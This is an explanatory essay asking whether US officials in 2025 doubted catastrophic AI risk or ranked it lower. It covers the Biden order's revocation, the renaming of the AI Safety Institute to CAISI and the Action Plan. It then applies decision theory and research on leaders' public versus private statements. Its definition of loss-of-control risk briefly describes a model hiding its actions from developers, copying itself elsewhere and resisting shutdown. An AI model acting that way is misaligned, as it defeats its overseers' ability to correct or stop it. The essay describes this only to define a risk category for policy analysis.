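# Did US officials stop believing in catastrophic AI risk in 2025, or rank it lower?

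## What changed in US policy on AI risk in 2025?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes or enables mass death, lasting loss of human control, or harm of similar scale. From late 2023 until January 2025, the US government ran a programme to measure and reduce that risk, and the companies building the most capable AI models had to report to it. In 2025 the second Trump administration cancelled the order that set up the programme, renamed the federal institute that tested models for dangerous abilities, and published a strategy for winning an AI race. Observers disagree about why. The officials in charge may have concluded that catastrophe was improbable, or they may have thought it possible but put other aims first, such as economic growth and a lead over China.

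### Misuse, loss of control and the Biden order

The two main kinds of catastrophic AI risk are misuse and loss of control. Misuse means people using AI to do harm, such as someone with no laboratory training getting enough step-by-step help from a chatbot to grow and release a dangerous virus. Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people cannot stop. In a typical example, a model hides what it is doing from its developers, copies itself onto computers they do not control, and keeps running after they try to shut it down.

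Federal policy addressed both misuse and loss of control before 2025. *Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, defined "dual-use foundation models" as large general-purpose models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples of such tasks. Two involve misuse: making it much easier for non-experts to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. The third is loss of control, described as "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

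The order told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, to make developers of such models report to the government. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the training process from attack, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs) and how they guarded those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which a team attacks a model to find its flaws, and what they had done in response. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, the reports had to include any tests the company had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, discover software vulnerabilities or replicate itself.

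Pending a more precise definition, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

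The order's reporting section required companies to give the government information but gave Commerce no power to block a release, so a company could in principle report an alarming test result and ship the model anyway. This was a fairly undemanding safeguard, which makes it more interesting that the next administration dropped it. But the order also covered civil rights, labour unions, consumer protection and privacy, so an official could dislike it for its passages on equity without having any view about bioweapons.

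### January to July 2025

Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's AI order the same day through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancels 78 Biden-era measures in a single list. The AI order is 59th, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank. In the opening section, Trump attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI. The revocation is therefore poor evidence about anyone's view of AI risk, because a new president cancelling his predecessor's orders in bulk might have done the same whether he thought the risk was serious or imaginary.

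Three days after revoking the Biden order, Trump replaced it with *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order does not contain the word "risk" or "safety". Trump told his science adviser, his AI and crypto adviser and his national security adviser to review everything that agencies had done under the Biden order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy, but could leave other actions in place. The US AI Safety Institute, a testing body that the Biden administration had set up inside the Commerce Department in 2023, survived for the time being. The three advisers had 180 days to produce an action plan.

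Vice President JD Vance presented this change to a foreign audience on 11 February, when he told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* quotes the line with approval. More than 60 nations, including China, signed the summit's declaration on safe and trustworthy AI, but the United States did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*.

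On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he justified the change by saying that people had for too long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He added, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." Lutnick was criticizing regulators and their motives, and he did not claim that AI models were harmless. He also promised in the statement that CAISI would keep the models secure to national security standards.

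The institute's work changed less than its name. CAISI was to be industry's main point of contact in government, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and test models for dangerous capabilities. The department said this testing would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These are all misuse risks, and the list omits the risk of a model evading its developers' control, which Biden's order had named explicitly. But "such as" leaves the list open, and the department did assign CAISI to look for backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior" in AI systems made by adversaries. The statement therefore suggests that loss of control had become a lower priority, but it doesn't show whether Lutnick or anyone else had examined the idea and rejected it.

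The White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" on 23 July, along with three executive orders on ideological bias in the AI that agencies buy, exports of American AI, and permits for data centres. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing the following January, describes the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the drafting and drew on more than 10,000 public comments. The plan's main theme is racing, but an introductory passage quoted by the think tank CNAS (2025) also includes commitments to prevent misuse and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI".

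### The officials

Six people matter most to the question of belief.

- Donald Trump, the president, signed both January orders.
- JD Vance, the vice president, made the Paris address his first major policy speech in office.
- David Sacks, a venture capital investor, was the White House adviser on AI and crypto. Trump chose him in December 2024. As Bose reported for Reuters, he left in March 2026 after reaching the end of his time as a special government employee, a status that allows 130 days of work in twelve months. He then became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers.
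- Michael Kratsios has directed OSTP since the Senate confirmed him in March 2025. He had been chief technology officer of the United States in Trump's first term, and he still ran OSTP in November 2026, when Donovan (2026), in *What’s Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, took issue with his views on research funding.
- Howard Lutnick is the commerce secretary, which puts CAISI under him. He too was still in office in November 2026, by then facing criticism over chip sales to China that the CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* article describes.
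- Dean Ball, a policy analyst, worked at OSTP for part of 2025 and was the main staff drafter of the Action Plan.

Ball's name is not on the Plan. When it came out, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that its official authors were Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who was also acting national security adviser. Because several people shaped the Plan, a given sentence may reflect what Ball thought, what Sacks would accept, or what nobody bothered to remove. Reading the document as any one person's belief is therefore risky.

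The people making AI policy have also changed. By June 2026, influence was passing from Sacks and his colleague Sriram Krishnan to a broader group that included Lutnick, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). In October, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, took over the White House AI portfolio, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026). A policy shift may therefore mean that somebody changed their mind or that somebody else is now making the decisions.

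The people who wrote Biden's order left government in January 2025, and different people came in. Some of the new officials may never have shared the fear behind the old policy, so "stopped believing" may describe the government as a whole better than it describes anyone in it. There are two comparisons to make for each new official, one with their predecessors' views and one with their own views a few years earlier.

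### Two explanations

Officials may have come to think that an AI catastrophe was less probable, or would be less severe, than the earlier policy assumed. Or their estimate of the danger may have stayed about the same while other aims, such as beating China or keeping regulators away from a young industry, came to matter more to them. Either change could lead an official to sign the same order.

Both accounts have had proponents. In *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a Platformer column from spring 2026, the technology journalist Casey Newton writes that Trump officials in 2025 held the then common view that fears about AI capabilities are "dramatically overstated". On this account, officials had lowered their estimate of the risk, or at least had a low one. Newton's evidence is mostly rhetoric. Vance spoke of "hand-wringing about safety", Sacks spoke of a "doomer industrial complex",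 and Kratsios complained that international efforts to govern AI "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, an AI company that was in a legal fight with the administration at the time.) Such remarks fit disbelief well, but a politician might also make them about a danger he privately took seriously if he thought that talk of it was helping his opponents.

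A month after Lutnick's announcement, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) took the other view in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*. They saw in the new name "a deeper change in national priorities towards AI development", away from reducing long-term risks and towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. But a change in priorities doesn't show whether officials still believed in the risk. If they had decided it was tiny, they would have made reducing it a lower priority for that reason alone.

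A comment by a staff member at IAPS, an AI policy think tank, is better evidence that officials ranked the risk lower. In a reaction to the Action Plan published by IAPS, the staff member wrote that the administration "demonstrates awareness of this critical balancing act between risk and reward". Officials who weigh risk against reward presumably believe there is some risk.

Part of the disagreement seems to come from people relying on different sources. Newton quotes officials' remarks, while the IAPS commenter worked from the Plan. The blogger thezvi noticed the difference at the time, and in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good* called the Plan's actual proposals "far superior to the rhetoric". The officials' speeches tend to suggest disbelief in catastrophic risk, while the Plan suggests something closer to a trade-off.

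### Why the answer matters

The two explanations differ in what could change policy. If officials doubted the danger, evidence of it should move them, such as a test showing that a model gives real help with a weapon, or an incident in which a model escapes its developers' control. If they accepted the danger but ranked it below the race with China, they would learn little from another alarming test. Someone trying to persuade them would do better to argue, for instance, that testing need not slow American companies down, or that an unsafe model would cause the United States to lose the race.

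Officials' beliefs about AI risk also affect how they compete with China. An essay in UnHerd (2025) divides Washington's national security hawks, who all want to stay ahead, into those who want to accelerate American AI and those who would rather obstruct China's. According to the essay, the more officials fear advanced AI itself, the more they lean towards obstruction, because beating China is worth little if the United States then loses control of the AI it has built. If so, even a modest change in an official's estimate of the risk could affect decisions about chip exports, which appear unrelated to AI safety.

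In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The administration then moved part of the way back towards oversight with a voluntary scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that the scheme shares some tasks with Biden's order.

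## How does believing a risk is small differ from giving it low priority?

It is easy to define the difference between doubting a danger and ranking it below other aims, but much harder to tell from a record of someone's decisions which one explains them. A simple model of a single decision helps explain why.

### A rule for adopting a safeguard

Suppose an official has to decide on a safeguard, such as a duty on AI companies to report dangerous test results. One reasonable rule is to adopt it whenever

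p × e × w × L > C

where:

- p is the probability of catastrophe without the safeguard, as the official sees it.
- e is the share of that risk the official thinks the safeguard would remove.
- w is the weight the official gives to the loss compared with other aims. An official with w = 1 counts the loss in full. An official who cares less about harm abroad, or harm after the next election, has a lower w.
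- L is the size of the loss if the catastrophe happens.
- C is the cost of the safeguard as the official sees it, in the same units as L. It includes money, delay, political trouble and any ground lost to China.

Anyone deciding whether a safeguard is worth the trouble weighs roughly these factors. Officials don't multiply them together, and the values below are invented.

A hypothetical official puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%, thinks the safeguard would cut that chance by 10%, sets the loss at 10,000 and gives that loss full weight (1). The benefit is 0.02 × 0.10 × 1 × 10,000 = 20. The safeguard costs 10, so the official adopts it. The table shows what happens if the official then changes their mind about one thing. The last column is for a safeguard that works equally well but costs 3.

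| What changes | Benefit | Adopts the safeguard costing 10? | Adopts the safeguard costing 3? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| p falls from 2% to 0.5% | 5 | No | Yes |
| w falls from 1 to 0.25 | 5 | No | Yes |
| e falls from 10% to 2.5% | 5 | No | Yes |
| Costs triple | 20 | No (the cost is now 30) | Yes (the cost is now 9) |

A fall in p is a lowered estimate, because the official has come to think catastrophe is less likely. A fall in L is also a lowered estimate. For example, an official might decide that the worst AI-aided attack would kill thousands of people rather than millions. Cutting L to 2,500 also reduces the benefit to 5.

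When w falls, the official still sees a 2% chance of catastrophe but gives it lower priority relative to, say, economic growth. When e falls, the official is as worried as before but has decided that the safeguard would do little, perhaps because developers in other countries would carry on regardless.

A rise in C is harder to classify. It fits best under lowered priority, since the official's view of the danger hasn't changed and other aims now matter more to the decision. But the cause may be a factual belief. If an official who assumed Chinese companies were two years behind American ones learns that the gap is six months, they will think any delay does more harm, even if they care no more about China than before. Lowered priority can therefore reflect factual beliefs as well as values, and an argument about how much delay the safeguard would cause might change this official's mind.

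The two changes can also happen together, and one may lead to the other. Halving both p and w also gives a benefit of 5. Economists have written extensively about motivated beliefs, in which people's wishes distort their estimates. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) cites findings that people overestimate the chances of political events they like, but warns that some of this may be measurement error. An official who badly wants to win an AI race has a reason to believe the race is safe. In that case, a change in priorities would come first and a lower estimate would follow.

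### What keeping a cheap safeguard shows

The official in the example keeps the safeguard costing 3 whether p or w is cut, so keeping it doesn't show which one was cut. It does count against outright disbelief, because someone who thought catastrophe practically impossible, with p at 0.01%, would see a benefit of 0.1 and drop even that safeguard.

An outsider can learn a little more from the two decisions together. If the official keeps the safeguard costing 3 and rejects the one costing 10, the benefit must lie between 3 and 10. With e and L as above, that puts p × w between 0.3% and 1%. If w is at most 1, the official must think the chance of catastrophe is at least 0.3%. But the two decisions don't give a useful upper limit for p. An official who thinks catastrophe is 10% likely and gives it a twentieth of its full weight makes the same choices as one who thinks it is 0.5% likely and gives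 it full weight.

A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. Suppose nine in ten officials who lowered their estimate of the risk would keep the cheap safeguard, and so would nine in ten who lowered its priority. The ratio is then 1, so seeing an official keep the safeguard should not change how likely an observer thinks each explanation is.

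Even the floor of 0.3% may not hold, because a safeguard can have other uses. A government might test AI models for hacking ability mainly because it wants to use that ability itself. It would then keep the tests even if p were zero.

### Separate estimates for separate dangers

So far, p has covered every kind of catastrophe. But an official may believe some dangers are real and reject others, which is the narrowed-risk explanation. We can model this by giving each danger its own p and adding up the benefits.

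Suppose the official's 2% consists of a 1% chance of catastrophic misuse and a 1% chance of catastrophic loss of control, with the same L for both. A general safeguard that cuts each risk by 10% is worth 10 + 10 = 20, as before. Suppose the official then decides that loss of control is science fiction and lowers the estimate for it to 0.1%.

- The general safeguard is now worth 10 + 1 = 11, which is still just enough to justify a cost of 10.
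- A safeguard against bioweapons alone that removes 20% of the misuse risk is worth 20, the same as before the change.
- A safeguard against loss of control alone that removes 20% of that risk falls in value from 20 to 2. The official drops it even at a cost of 3.

An official with a narrowed view of the risk may therefore keep an expensive measure against one danger while dropping a cheap measure against another. A general fall in p or w would not normally produce that pattern, so the pattern is better evidence than whether any single safeguard was kept or dropped. CAISI's founding list of risks to test fits the pattern a little, because it omits loss of control.

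Still, doubts about the remedy could produce the same pattern. An official might take loss of control seriously but think nobody yet knows how to test for it. If p is 1% for loss of control and e is only 2%, the benefit is again 2.

### Deriving beliefs from choices

The difficulty of telling p and w apart is a simple example of what economists call the identification problem, in which several combinations of belief and preference would produce the same observed choice. Economists and philosophers encountered it when they tried to infer people's beliefs from their behaviour.

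The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in work published in 1931, thought that a person's choices could reveal how strongly they believed something. Bradley summarizes the method in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*. Ramsey begins with a proposition that the person thinks is as likely to be true as false, and that is "ethically neutral", meaning its truth doesn't matter to them. The proposition that a coin will land heads usually qualifies. Someone who prefers a bicycle to a radio, but doesn't mind which prize goes with heads and which with tails, must think heads and tails equally likely.

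Ramsey can then use the coin to build a scale of value. If she likes a third prize exactly as much as the coin toss, its value is halfway between those of the radio and the bicycle. With enough prizes on the scale, Ramsey can work out her other beliefs from her choices. For example, the radio could score 0 and the bicycle 1. If she is then indifferent between a prize worth 0.3 and a ticket that wins the bicycle if it rains tomorrow and the radio if it doesn't, she thinks the chance of rain is 30%.

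This works only if a bicycle is as good to her on a wet day as on a dry one. The American statistician Leonard Savage, who gave the theory its standard form in 1954, proved that if a person's choices are consistent in certain ways, she acts as though she had a definite probability for every event and picked whatever had the highest expected value. For those probabilities to be unique, he also had to assume that the value of each outcome doesn't depend on which event occurs.

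Savage took care to isolate belief in his own illustration. A man holds a brown egg and a white egg, and Savage wants to know which he thinks is more likely to be good. Savage offers him a dollar if the egg he picks turns out to be good, and promises to exchange both eggs for fresh ones whatever happens. The exchange removes the man's stake in the eggs themselves, so his guess reflects only what he believes about them. No one can make an official a similar promise that would remove their stake in whether an AI catastrophe happens.

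The economist Robert Aumann raised the general objection in letters to Savage, using the example of a man whose wife is gravely ill. Savage conceded that "the problem is serious" and said he would live with it until something better came along. Economists now call this the problem of state-dependent utility, because how much a person values something depends on the state of the world.

Tsakas works through a version with numbers. A disease has paralysed a woman's husband, and he may or may not recover. She will pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays out $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. But money may be worth more to her if he recovers and can enjoy it with her. If it is worth three times as much, the same choice implies that she thinks he has only a 75% chance.

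More choices of the same kind wouldn't help, because even a complete list of what the official would choose could fit both descriptions. Tsakas shows that one can replace a person's probabilities with almost any others and rescale the value of outcomes in each state so that the person's ranking of every available option stays the same. In the safeguard example, this means multiplying p by four and dividing w by four.

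*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) gives a political example closer to the case of AI. A foreigner wants to know who will win an election and watches how a local expert bets. The expert believes a certain candidate will win, but she regards his victory as such a disaster that she wouldn't care about any money she won if it happened, so she has no reason to bet on him. The foreigner wrongly concludes that she expects him to lose.

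Baccelli also develops Aumann's example of the sick wife. In one version, the husband, a surgeon, thinks there is a one in three chance that his wife's operation will kill her. If she dies, he will give up worldly things and money will become a burden to him. He would therefore rather hold a ticket that pays on an impossible event than one that pays on her death. Taken at face value, his bets would imply that he thinks her death is less likely than an impossible event.

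In the extreme case of human extinction, a bet can't reveal an official's beliefs about the risk. A bet that pays a million dollars if AI kills everyone is worth nothing to an official, whether the official thinks the chance is one in a million or one in two, because the official couldn't collect. In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, Karni and Schmeidler (1980) make the general point that a person may be indifferent to what an act would bring in some state of the world either because they give that state zero probability or because all the prizes are equally valuable to them once it occurs. Similarly, an official who would pay nothing for a safeguard that reduces the risk may think the risk has zero probability (p = 0) or give the harm no weight (w = 0).

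### The same problem without a catastrophe

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, shows that the difficulty also arises in ordinary decisions. One of his examples is the ultimatum game, an experiment in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can accept or refuse. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists had taken this as evidence that people like fairness.

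Manski imagines six types of proposer. Three want only to maximize their own money, and three care equally about both players' payoffs. Within each group, the proposers differ in how likely they think the other player is to accept a low offer. With $100 to divide, they behave as follows:

- A selfish proposer who thinks even a tiny offer has about an even chance of success gives $25.
- The other two selfish proposers think tiny offers will almost certainly fail, and each gives $50.
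- Two of the three fair-minded proposers also give $50.
- The remaining fair-minded proposer, who thinks the other player is certain to accept only if the offer is the whole $100, gives about $67.

Four of the six types offer $50, an even split, and two of those four are selfish. An offer of $25 or $67 would identify the proposer's type, but an offer of $50 doesn't reveal the motive. Something similar is probably true of AI policy. Officials of several kinds would drop an expensive safeguard and keep a cheap one, so that choice doesn't reveal their motive either.

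Economists have usually avoided the problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct, which lets them infer preferences from choices. Manski thinks this assumption is often "implausible in the extreme", since people face the same difficulties in working out the odds as the economists who study them. In his example from education research, young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what college would earn them. A researcher who assumes that they take it into account may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings.

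Commentators on AI policy can easily make this mistake. A writer who finds the danger obvious may assume that officials have seen the same evidence and drawn the same conclusion, and so decide that they don't care. Another, assuming that officials value human survival as much as anyone does, will decide that they don't believe in the danger. Both writers may be looking at the same executive order, but they interpret it differently because one has assumed what officials believe and the other has assumed what they value.

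### Asking for forecasts

Manski proposes asking people for their probabilities directly. Since the early 1990s, economists have run surveys in which people put percentages on events such as losing their job, becoming a victim of crime or dying. In principle, such a survey would distinguish between the two officials who both reject the safeguard costing 10, because one would answer 0.5% and the other 2%.

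An official might not answer honestly. The usual way to encourage honest forecasts is to pay for accuracy. The most popular method, the quadratic scoring rule, pays a forecaster a flat amount minus a penalty that grows with the square of the error. A forecaster who is neutral about financial risk earns the most on average by reporting exactly what they believe.

But Tsakas points out that this works only if the forecaster has no stake in the event. If money is worth less to them when the event happens, they will report a lower probability than they believe. Under the quadratic rule, the odds they report equal their true odds multiplied by the relative value of money in the two outcomes. If an official believes catastrophe is 2% likely, and a dollar after a catastrophe is worth a quarter of a dollar now to them, their best report is about 0.5%. The reward for accuracy therefore makes them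 seem to doubt a risk they believe in.

Tsakas gets round this by asking about something else, in which the person has no stake. In his example, the paralysed husband has a 50% chance of receiving a new drug in a trial, and his wife doesn't know whether he got it. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care whether he had the drug or the placebo. Suppose she says there is an 80% chance that he had the drug if he recovers and a 40% chance if he doesn't. Since the overall chance that he had it is 50%, her answers are consistent only if she thinks he is 25% likely to recover (0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%).

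That 25% includes the chance that the drug helps him. She thinks there is a 5% chance that he got the placebo and will recover (25% × 20%), and he had a 50% chance of getting the placebo. Her estimate of his chance of recovering without the drug is therefore 10% (5% ÷ 50%), which she has revealed without being asked how likely he is to recover.

The method relies on further assumptions, for instance that she accepts the 50% figure and thinks the placebo makes no difference. Applying it to AI would take some ingenuity, and a cabinet secretary would be unlikely to take part. But it shows that the identification problem is not hopeless in principle.

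### Changing one term at a time

A hypothetical question can separate how much someone minds a risk from how likely they think it is, by asking what they would do if they accepted a given probability. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) proposed separating beliefs from values by combining a person's actual preferences with those they would have if they accepted a given set of probabilities. Karni and Schmeidler's earlier paper illustrates the idea with a football fan who might say he would watch the match on television if the forecast gave a 10% or higher chance of rain. His answer shows how much he minds getting wet, whatever he currently thinks about the weather.

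For AI, we could ask each official whether they would adopt the safeguard if they became convinced that the chance of catastrophe was 2%. The official who had lowered p would say yes, because the benefit would return to 20, while the official who had lowered w would say no, because they already think the chance is 2%.

*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (Karni and Mongin, 2000) showed that the 1983 system doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because the answer depends on which hypothetical probabilities the researcher picks. It also showed that a system Karni and Schmeidler had designed does guarantee one.

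The more basic limitation is that no one can observe a person acting on a hypothetical preference. Baccelli argues that every complete solution has to go beyond actual choices in this way. He later became more hopeful about part of the problem, arguing in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019) that it can be solved even when the person cannot influence the event.

Officials have some influence over whether AI causes a catastrophe, so in theory their choices can reveal how much they value avoiding one. Karni and Schmeidler mention a traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land, which changes his own chance of survival and shows something about how he values it. Likewise, if outsiders knew that an official expected a safeguard to cut the risk from 2% to 1.8%, and saw that the official would pay up to 20 for it, they could work out that w × L was 10,000. But outsiders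 rarely know how much risk the official thinks a safeguard will remove, so in practice this method helps only partly.

New evidence of danger is a more practical test, because it changes p and may not change the other terms. Suppose both officials agree that the chance of catastrophe is 2.4% if AI models soon gain some dangerous ability, and 0.4% if they don't. The official who accepts the danger thinks the ability is 80% likely to arrive, which gives an overall estimate of 2%. The official who doubts it thinks the ability is 5% likely to arrive, which gives 0.5%. If a company then releases a model with that ability, both estimates should rise to 2.4%.

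Both officials' estimates rise to 2.4%. For the official who had doubted the danger and has w = 1, the safeguard's benefit rises from 5 to 24, which exceeds its cost of 10, so they adopt it. For the official who had accepted the danger but has w = 0.25, the benefit rises only from 5 to 6, so they still reject it. The official who started with the lower estimate reacts more because the news surprised them more.

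The test fails if the evidence surprises everybody. Suppose the news made both officials multiply their estimates by four, to 2% and 8%. The benefit would then be 20 for each, and both would adopt the safeguard. So a policy change after an alarming event is good evidence of earlier disbelief only if people who took the danger seriously had already expected something like it. The event also has to leave C and e roughly unchanged, and an impressive new model could easily change C by making the race seem closer or more valuable.

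The table sets out what each explanation predicts, on the assumption that only one thing has changed.

| Explanation | Forecast of catastrophe | Cheap safeguards | Costly safeguards | Reaction to new evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowered estimate | Lower than before | Keeps them unless the estimate is near zero | Drops them | Supports safeguards again if the evidence of danger is surprising |
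| Lowered priority | About the same as before | Keeps most of them | Drops them | Changes little after expected evidence of danger, and more if safeguards turn out to cost less |
| Doubted remedy | About the same as before | Keeps those that seem to work | Drops those that seem not to work, and may back a different one | Changes little after evidence of danger, and more after evidence that a safeguard works |
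| Narrowed risk | Lower for some dangers and unchanged for others | Keeps those against accepted dangers and drops the rest | Keeps those against accepted dangers and drops the rest | Changes most after surprising evidence of a danger the official had rejected |

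## How far do official words and policies reveal what officials believe?

An official's choices rarely show whether they doubt a danger or give it low priority. Their statements may not settle the question either, because politicians have many reasons to say things they don't believe. Political scientists have tried to find out how often they do, and most of the evidence comes from war and diplomacy.

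### Leaders in public and behind closed doors

The best test compares a leader's speeches with records of what that leader said in private. Such records are scarce. Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon taped conversations in the White House, Henry Kissinger recorded his phone calls, and aides wrote down what Hitler said at dinner. Few Western politicians seem to have taped themselves since Watergate.

The political scientist Jonathan Renshon (2009) compared Kennedy's official speeches from the summer of 1962 with transcripts of his private discussions from the same period to study his "operational code". This means his general beliefs about politics, such as whether it is mostly harmony or conflict and how much control anyone has over events. Researchers estimate these beliefs largely from verbs. For example, a leader who mostly describes other people as threatening and attacking scores as seeing a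 hostile world. Kostoulas (2019), in *The Public and Private Beliefs of Margaret Thatcher*, reports that Renshon found the public and private codes "remarkably similar". This is a fairly strong result because Kennedy's speeches were composed in advance, unlike what he said in meetings.

Leaders' public and private words may match less closely in a crisis, when they have the most reason to control what an opponent hears. Marfleet (2000), in *The Operational Code of John F. Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, applied operational code analysis to Kennedy's words from October 1962 and found evidence that he was belligerent in private at the start of the crisis.

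Saddam Hussein left a much larger private record. After invading Iraq in 2003, American forces found recordings of thousands of his meetings and phone calls. He had wanted a record of what his ministers promised him, and he didn't expect outsiders to hear it. Dyson and Raleigh (2014) compared 58,000 words of this private talk with 330,000 words from his speeches and interviews between 1977 and 2000, all on international affairs. Software scored both sets on four traits:

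- how hostile he made other actors sound
- how hostile he made his own and Iraq's conduct sound
- how much control he seemed to think he had over events
- how complex his thinking was, judged by whether he favoured words like "approximately" or words like "absolutely".

Dyson and Raleigh compared each of Saddam's scores with the average for 110 world leaders. They did this for everything he said, and separately for what he said about the United States, Iran and Israel, which gave 16 pairs of public and private scores. In 13 of the 16 pairs, both scores fell on the same side of the average. Saddam sounded hostile to the world both in public and in private.

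The main difference was that he spoke in more definite terms in public and allowed for more complexity in private. He also sounded far more aggressive in private when he talked about Iraq's conduct towards the United States. His public and private scores on that measure were 3.4 standard deviations apart, although the private score rests on only about 7,000 words. Someone who had only his speeches would have been right about whom he regarded as enemies, but would have underestimated how aggressively he talked about dealing with the United States, the strongest of them.

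These studies give some reason to take officials at their word. If an official keeps saying that fears about AI are overblown, a sensible first guess is that he thinks something like that. But the method is too coarse to show much more. Counting verbs can show that a leader sees the world as hostile, but not whether an official puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5% or 2%. The difference that Dyson and Raleigh found is also a problem here, because an official who privately thinks "probably overblown, but I can't rule it out" may drop the second half in front of an audience, and that half separates someone who believes there is a small risk from someone who believes there is none.

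There are other reasons to be cautious about the Saddam tapes. He was a dictator with no election to win, and he may have been performing for his advisers, as Dyson and Raleigh acknowledge. Kostoulas gives a contrasting example from a democracy. Margaret Thatcher appeared calm and determined during the Falklands War, but in private memoirs written the following year she described "anguish", "guilt" and "worry". She still fought the war, and an official could likewise privately fear AI without that fear changing any decision.

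### Why officials may say something else

Officials' public statements may not reveal what they believe, partly because people adjust what they say about politics to protect their image. According to Bocconi University's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, the economist Luca Braghieri found that concern about social image makes public statements up to 50% less informative about private views. That figure may not apply to senior officials, who have more practice at speaking in public and more at stake when they do.

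Officials also speak to several audiences at once. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, give the example of Richard Nixon's "silent majority" speech of November 1969, in which he asked Americans to support his policy in Vietnam. The North Vietnamese heard it too, and accused him of using "perfidious tricks" to undermine secret peace talks. When Vance spoke in Paris in February 2025, his listeners included European regulators, American technology companies and voters at home. A line aimed at one of these groups may be weak evidence of how serious he thinks a risk is.

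Bargaining gives officials another reason to misstate their beliefs. Governments in a dispute want to look resolute, whatever they privately think. In an AI race, an official who admitted fearing the technology might lead rivals to expect an American slowdown, so even a worried official has reason to sound confident. But an official who wants tighter export controls has reason to exaggerate what an adversary could do with AI.

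Loyalty can also shape what officials say, without their lying. Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the AI Action Plan, described the White House hiring process after he left government, in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. The Presidential Personnel Office asks candidates questions to check that they will be "a faithful agent of the agenda that the president wants to execute". Ball said every administration does this, but he was struck that the questions also tested whether candidates could predict what position the president would take on an issue and argue convincingly for that prediction. His example was common law liability for AI, which the interviewers knew the candidate had never discussed with Trump.

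A person who passes this test has shown that they can argue well for what someone else probably thinks. They may think it too, and many people who apply to work for a president presumably agree with him on most things. But their later remarks on AI risk could be sincere or could be a forecast of what Trump thinks, and the two would sound the same. If several officials are all forecasting Trump's view, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

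Motivated reasoning differs from deliberate insincerity because the official means what they say. Research on the American public suggests that it could also be more common. According to Northwestern University, researchers invented plausible but false stories critical of Democrats or Republicans and asked people around a presidential election whether they had seen or believed them. Few people claimed to, which suggests that most don't give false answers just to support their side. Partisan bias grew as the election approached, then fell back. Officials are a different population, but they face something like election-season pressure all the time.

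An official who has reasoned this way has actually lowered their estimate of catastrophic AI risk. But officials can also sound as though they have lowered it when they haven't, because of their audience, bargaining or loyalty.

### How observers read words and actions

Theorists of diplomacy usually treat actions that involve sacrifice or risk as better evidence of a government's intentions than words. Peaceful and hostile governments can both send a signal that involves neither, so it doesn't help to tell them apart. Some theorists add that a public threat is risky too, because a leader who makes one and then backs down will look weak.

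Katagiri and Min tested these ideas on the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union tried to force the Western powers out of West Berlin. They collected more than 18,000 documents: State Department telegrams recording what Soviet officials said in private, translations of Soviet public statements, and internal White House papers. They labelled about 1,900 passages by hand, marking whether the Soviets expressed a willingness to use force or, in the White House papers, whether US officials perceived one, and then trained a statistical model to label the rest. They also used newspaper reports to identify 91 hostile actions, mostly cases in which military convoys or transports were stopped or detained.

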